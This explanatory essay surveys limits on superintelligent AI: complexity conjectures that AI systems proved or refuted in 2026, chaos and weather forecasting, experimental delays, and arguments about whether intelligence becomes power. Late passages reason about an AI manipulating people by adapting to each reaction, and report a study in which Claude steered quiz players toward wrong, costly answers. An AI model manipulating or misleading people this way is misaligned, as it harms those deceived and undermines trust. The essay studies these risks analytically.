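Many supposed limits on computation are only conjectures, and some were overturned in 2026, though the most famous one was not. Computer scientist Lance Fortnow illustrates it in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) with the task of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group means looking up 300 × 299 ÷ 2 = 44,850 friendships, but among three billion users there are more than 10²²²⁸ possible groups of 300. A computer with the mass of the Earth, running at Bremermann's limit since the Big Bang, would have processed fewer than 10⁹³ bits.

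So trying every group is hopeless, but a fast method might exist. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class whose answers it can check quickly. If P = NP, the Facebook problem and tens of thousands of others all have fast methods; otherwise, none of them does.

The P versus NP problem was open as of 3 December 2026. In a 2019 poll mentioned in Croucher's *Pope Francis Saw the ‘Gates of Hell,’* 88 per cent of respondents bet on P ≠ NP. Fortnow agrees but expects no proof in his lifetime, by a person or a machine, because nobody has a good approach. One of his readers objected that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematical research, and that other problems once looked just as hopeless. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson is more hopeful about a proof. He put his confidence in P ≠ NP at 96 per cent in *I’ve been drinking wine in my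 kitchen* (2026), and a day later wrote that a proof felt "not far".

In October, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two other conjectures with an algorithm that Claude discovered. The first conjecture concerned 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three of *n* numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps, and many researchers assumed that no method could have a smaller exponent. They assumed the same about n³ for finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. The algorithm lowers the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

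The practical gain is tiny. For a billion numbers, the new 3SUM exponent reduces the steps needed by less than 2 per cent, even ignoring the method's overheads. It would halve the steps only once the input reached about 2¹²⁵⁰ numbers.

Later that month, OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns 3SAT, the problem of choosing "true" or "false" for each of *n* variables to satisfy a list of conditions that each involve at most three variables. Trying every choice takes about 2ⁿ steps, and the hypothesis was that any method needs at least 2^(εn) steps for some fixed ε greater than zero. In the new algorithms, the exponent grows very slightly more slowly than *n*. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) calculates that no algorithm of this type would help with general 3SAT problems below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, far more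 than the number of atoms in the visible universe (about 2²⁶⁶).

*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that an older, weaker conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, can replace the refuted one in many arguments. The limits derived in those arguments still follow, but with slightly smaller exponents.

AI has also proved limits that were previously only conjectured. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) writes that a lower bound on matrix multiplication surprised him even more than the discovery of the right exponent, because he had expected such a bound to be nearly as hard to prove as P ≠ NP.

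| Conjectured limit | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| P ≠ NP | Open |
| VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP | Proved |
| Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes substantially more than n² steps | Proved, with an exponent of exactly 9/4 |
| For many optimisation problems, even a slightly better approximation is as hard as any problem in NP | Proved, through the Unique Games Conjecture |
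| Quantum computers have no enormous advantage on a certain class of problems with random inputs | Proved, through the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture |
| 3SUM and shortest paths need exponents of 2 and 3 | Refuted |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | Refuted |
| Satisfiability Hypothesis | Open |

Even a proved limit of this kind may matter little in practice, since it usually concerns the hardest cases. Finding the shortest tour of a set of cities is as hard as any problem in NP, yet in 2006 researchers found the shortest tour through 85,900 points on a computer chip. Conversely, Basu and Sabin (2026) point out in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* that a proof of P = NP might not provide a method fast enough to use.

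### Chaos and the weather

Limits on prediction can bind much sooner. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, use this to argue that some tasks have a low ceiling, where even unlimited intelligence would not do very well. If the error multiplies at a steady rate λ, a forecast stays useful for a time T:

T = (1/λ) × ln(tolerance ÷ initial error)

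The tolerance is the largest error that still leaves the forecast useful. In a simplified atmosphere where errors double every two days, λ = ln 2 ÷ 2, or about 0.35 per day.

| Initial error, as a share of the tolerance | Useful forecast |
|---|---|
| 1/32 | 10 days |
| 1/32,000 | 30 days |
| 1/32,000,000 | 50 days |

Heninger and Johnson note that weather simulations do worse than historical averages after about ten days. Measuring the weather a thousand times more accurately extends useful forecasts by about 20 days, and another thousandfold improvement adds only another 20.

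Better measurements would probably extend real weather forecasts by less than the formula gives, because very small errors grow faster than large ones. Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated in 2019 that measuring the starting conditions ten times more accurately would extend forecasts for the middle latitudes by up to five days, compared with nearly seven in the simplified case. Some error will always remain. In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (2023), Heninger calculated that each bounce multiplies the uncertainty about the ball's position by about five, so an error the width of an atom grows to a couple of centimetres after 12 bounces.

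Researchers still disagree about how far ahead weather can be predicted. In 2025 Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim adjusted the starting conditions for GraphCast, a Google DeepMind weather model, and obtained skilful forecasts more than 30 days ahead, about twice the traditional limit. But they chose the adjustments using data on the weather that followed, which a real forecast could not use. An earlier study by Tobias Selz and George Craig found that another AI weather model failed to reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors, so such models may make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is.

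AI has nevertheless improved forecasts well short of the limit. According to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026), Google DeepMind's latest hurricane model is, on average, as accurate three days ahead as earlier models were two days ahead. In the simplified atmosphere, errors would have to be about 29 per cent smaller to gain a day. Michael Lowry, a hurricane specialist, reported a similar improvement in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026). In the season up to 6 September, the model predicted storms' paths five days ahead up to 30 per cent better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts. It only matched them on storm strength.

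Chaos also leaves some things predictable. Nobody can forecast the temperature in Paris on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer on average than January. Heninger and Johnson warn that in some systems even statistics such as averages change unpredictably. They think the human brain may be chaotic enough that some behaviour is inherently unpredictable, which would make people harder for a superintelligence to manipulate.

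That protection may be weaker than it sounds, because control does not always require long-range prediction. A good pinball player traps the ball on a flipper and aims again instead of calculating 12 bounces ahead. In 1990 the physicists Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed that small, well-timed corrections can hold a chaotic system in a chosen pattern. A manipulator who can watch each reaction and adjust has the same advantage over one who must plan the whole conversation beforehand.

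### Waiting for experiments and construction

Thinking faster helps only with the part of a project that consists of thinking. If the rest takes as long as before:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (share spent waiting + share spent thinking ÷ how much faster the thinking becomes)

Suppose a new drug takes three years to design and seven to test. If AI makes the design work a thousand times faster, the whole project still takes just over seven years, so it is only about 1.4 times faster overall. Construction causes similar delays. The Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, took about ten years to build, even though it reused an existing tunnel.

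In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei proposes thinking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", much as economists ask what one more worker or machine would add. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains nothing from more pilots. He writes that the slowness of the physical world, missing data, chaos, human rules and the laws of physics can limit even a very intelligent system.

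But Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around many of these obstacles over time. A more effective drug, for example, is quicker to test because its trial needs fewer patients. The number needed is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the drug's effect, so a drug with twice the effect needs about a quarter as many. The United States authorised its first Covid-19 vaccine within a year of the virus's genome being published. Amodei predicts that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. Even that would be only a tenfold acceleration, while the thinking itself might become thousands of times faster.

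### Does intelligence turn into power?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are more sceptical. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes intelligence from power, the ability to change one's surroundings. People today have much the same brains as people in the Stone Age but far more power, because they have better technology and institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread only as fast as organisations can adapt. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity, because their owners had to redesign the buildings and the work.

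They also make two testable predictions. They doubt that AI will do much better than trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think people are already close to the best possible performance at both.

Hurricanes differ from elections, but they show how hard it is to judge where a ceiling is. Trained people with excellent tools already produced the official hurricane forecasts, and an AI model still beat them. In a 2025 persuasion experiment by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, people or a Claude model tried to steer quiz players towards particular answers. Claude was more persuasive than people who earned a bonus for succeeding, even when it argued for wrong answers that cost the players money. The stakes were small, so the experiment does not show that an AI could persuade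 someone to give up their savings.

Chollet and the computer scientist Toby Walsh have questioned whether AI could improve itself without limit. In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), Chollet argued that most human ability lies in culture and tools rather than in individual brains, so a single superhuman brain would not achieve much by itself. He also wrote that science already improves itself, yet advances at a steady rate because each discovery is harder than the last. The burst of mathematical proofs in 2026 is hard to reconcile with a steady rate. But mathematics is unusual in needing no experiments or construction, so the proofs are weak evidence of how fast medicine or engineering could advance.

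Walsh's *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) points out that endless improvement can still have a ceiling. If a system first improves by half its original ability and each later gain is half the one before, the total never quite doubles:

1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 2

The ceiling depends heavily on how quickly the gains shrink. If each gain is 95 per cent of the previous one, the same series approaches 11. Nobody knows the real figure, or even how to measure ability in units that can be added up. So although Walsh's argument shows that runaway growth is not inevitable, it cannot be used to predict where growth would stop.

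None of these arguments puts the limit near human ability. An AI system could outperform people without forecasting the weather a year ahead or solving every problem in NP. The limits leave enormous room for improvement in computation and modest room in weather forecasting. The system's power would also depend on how much access people gave it to money, machines and other people, and on how well they could take that access back.

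### Deutsch on universal explainers

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch argues that people can achieve anything the laws of nature do not forbid, given the right knowledge. A being with all such knowledge could perhaps cure every disease, but it could not travel faster than light or solve the halting problem. It would also need time, energy and materials for everything it did. If two such beings wanted incompatible things, at least one would fail.

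Deutsch also believes that people are already "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that anyone can explain. A general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory, and he thinks the ability to create explanations is universal in a similar way. If so, a machine could think faster than people and remember more, but it could not understand anything that people could never understand. People could also use computers to narrow the gap in speed and memory.

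The comparison with computers does not fully establish this. Someone could carry out every step of a program by hand without understanding what it does, so being able to run any program does not guarantee being able to understand any explanation. Deutsch's argument also depends on his claim that human creativity has no built-in blind spots. That claim is hard to test because people would have trouble noticing an explanation they could not understand.

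The mathematics of 2026 gives his view some support. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson 2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who found OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help. She called one of its constructions "alien", but she was making sense of parts of the proof within a day. Alman and Vassilevska Williams understood Claude's algorithm well enough to simplify and strengthen it. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook 2026) reports that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published their own 18-page refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis a month after the AI versions. They used ChatGPT extensively but credit themselves with the main ideas.

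Even if Deutsch is right, a large enough difference in speed can matter as much as a difference in kind. A person doing one operation a second would need 32 million years to do what a chip running at 10¹⁵ operations a second does in one second. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis runs to 17 million lines of code, according to Croucher. Reading it at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days, and by then AI systems might have produced thousands more proofs.
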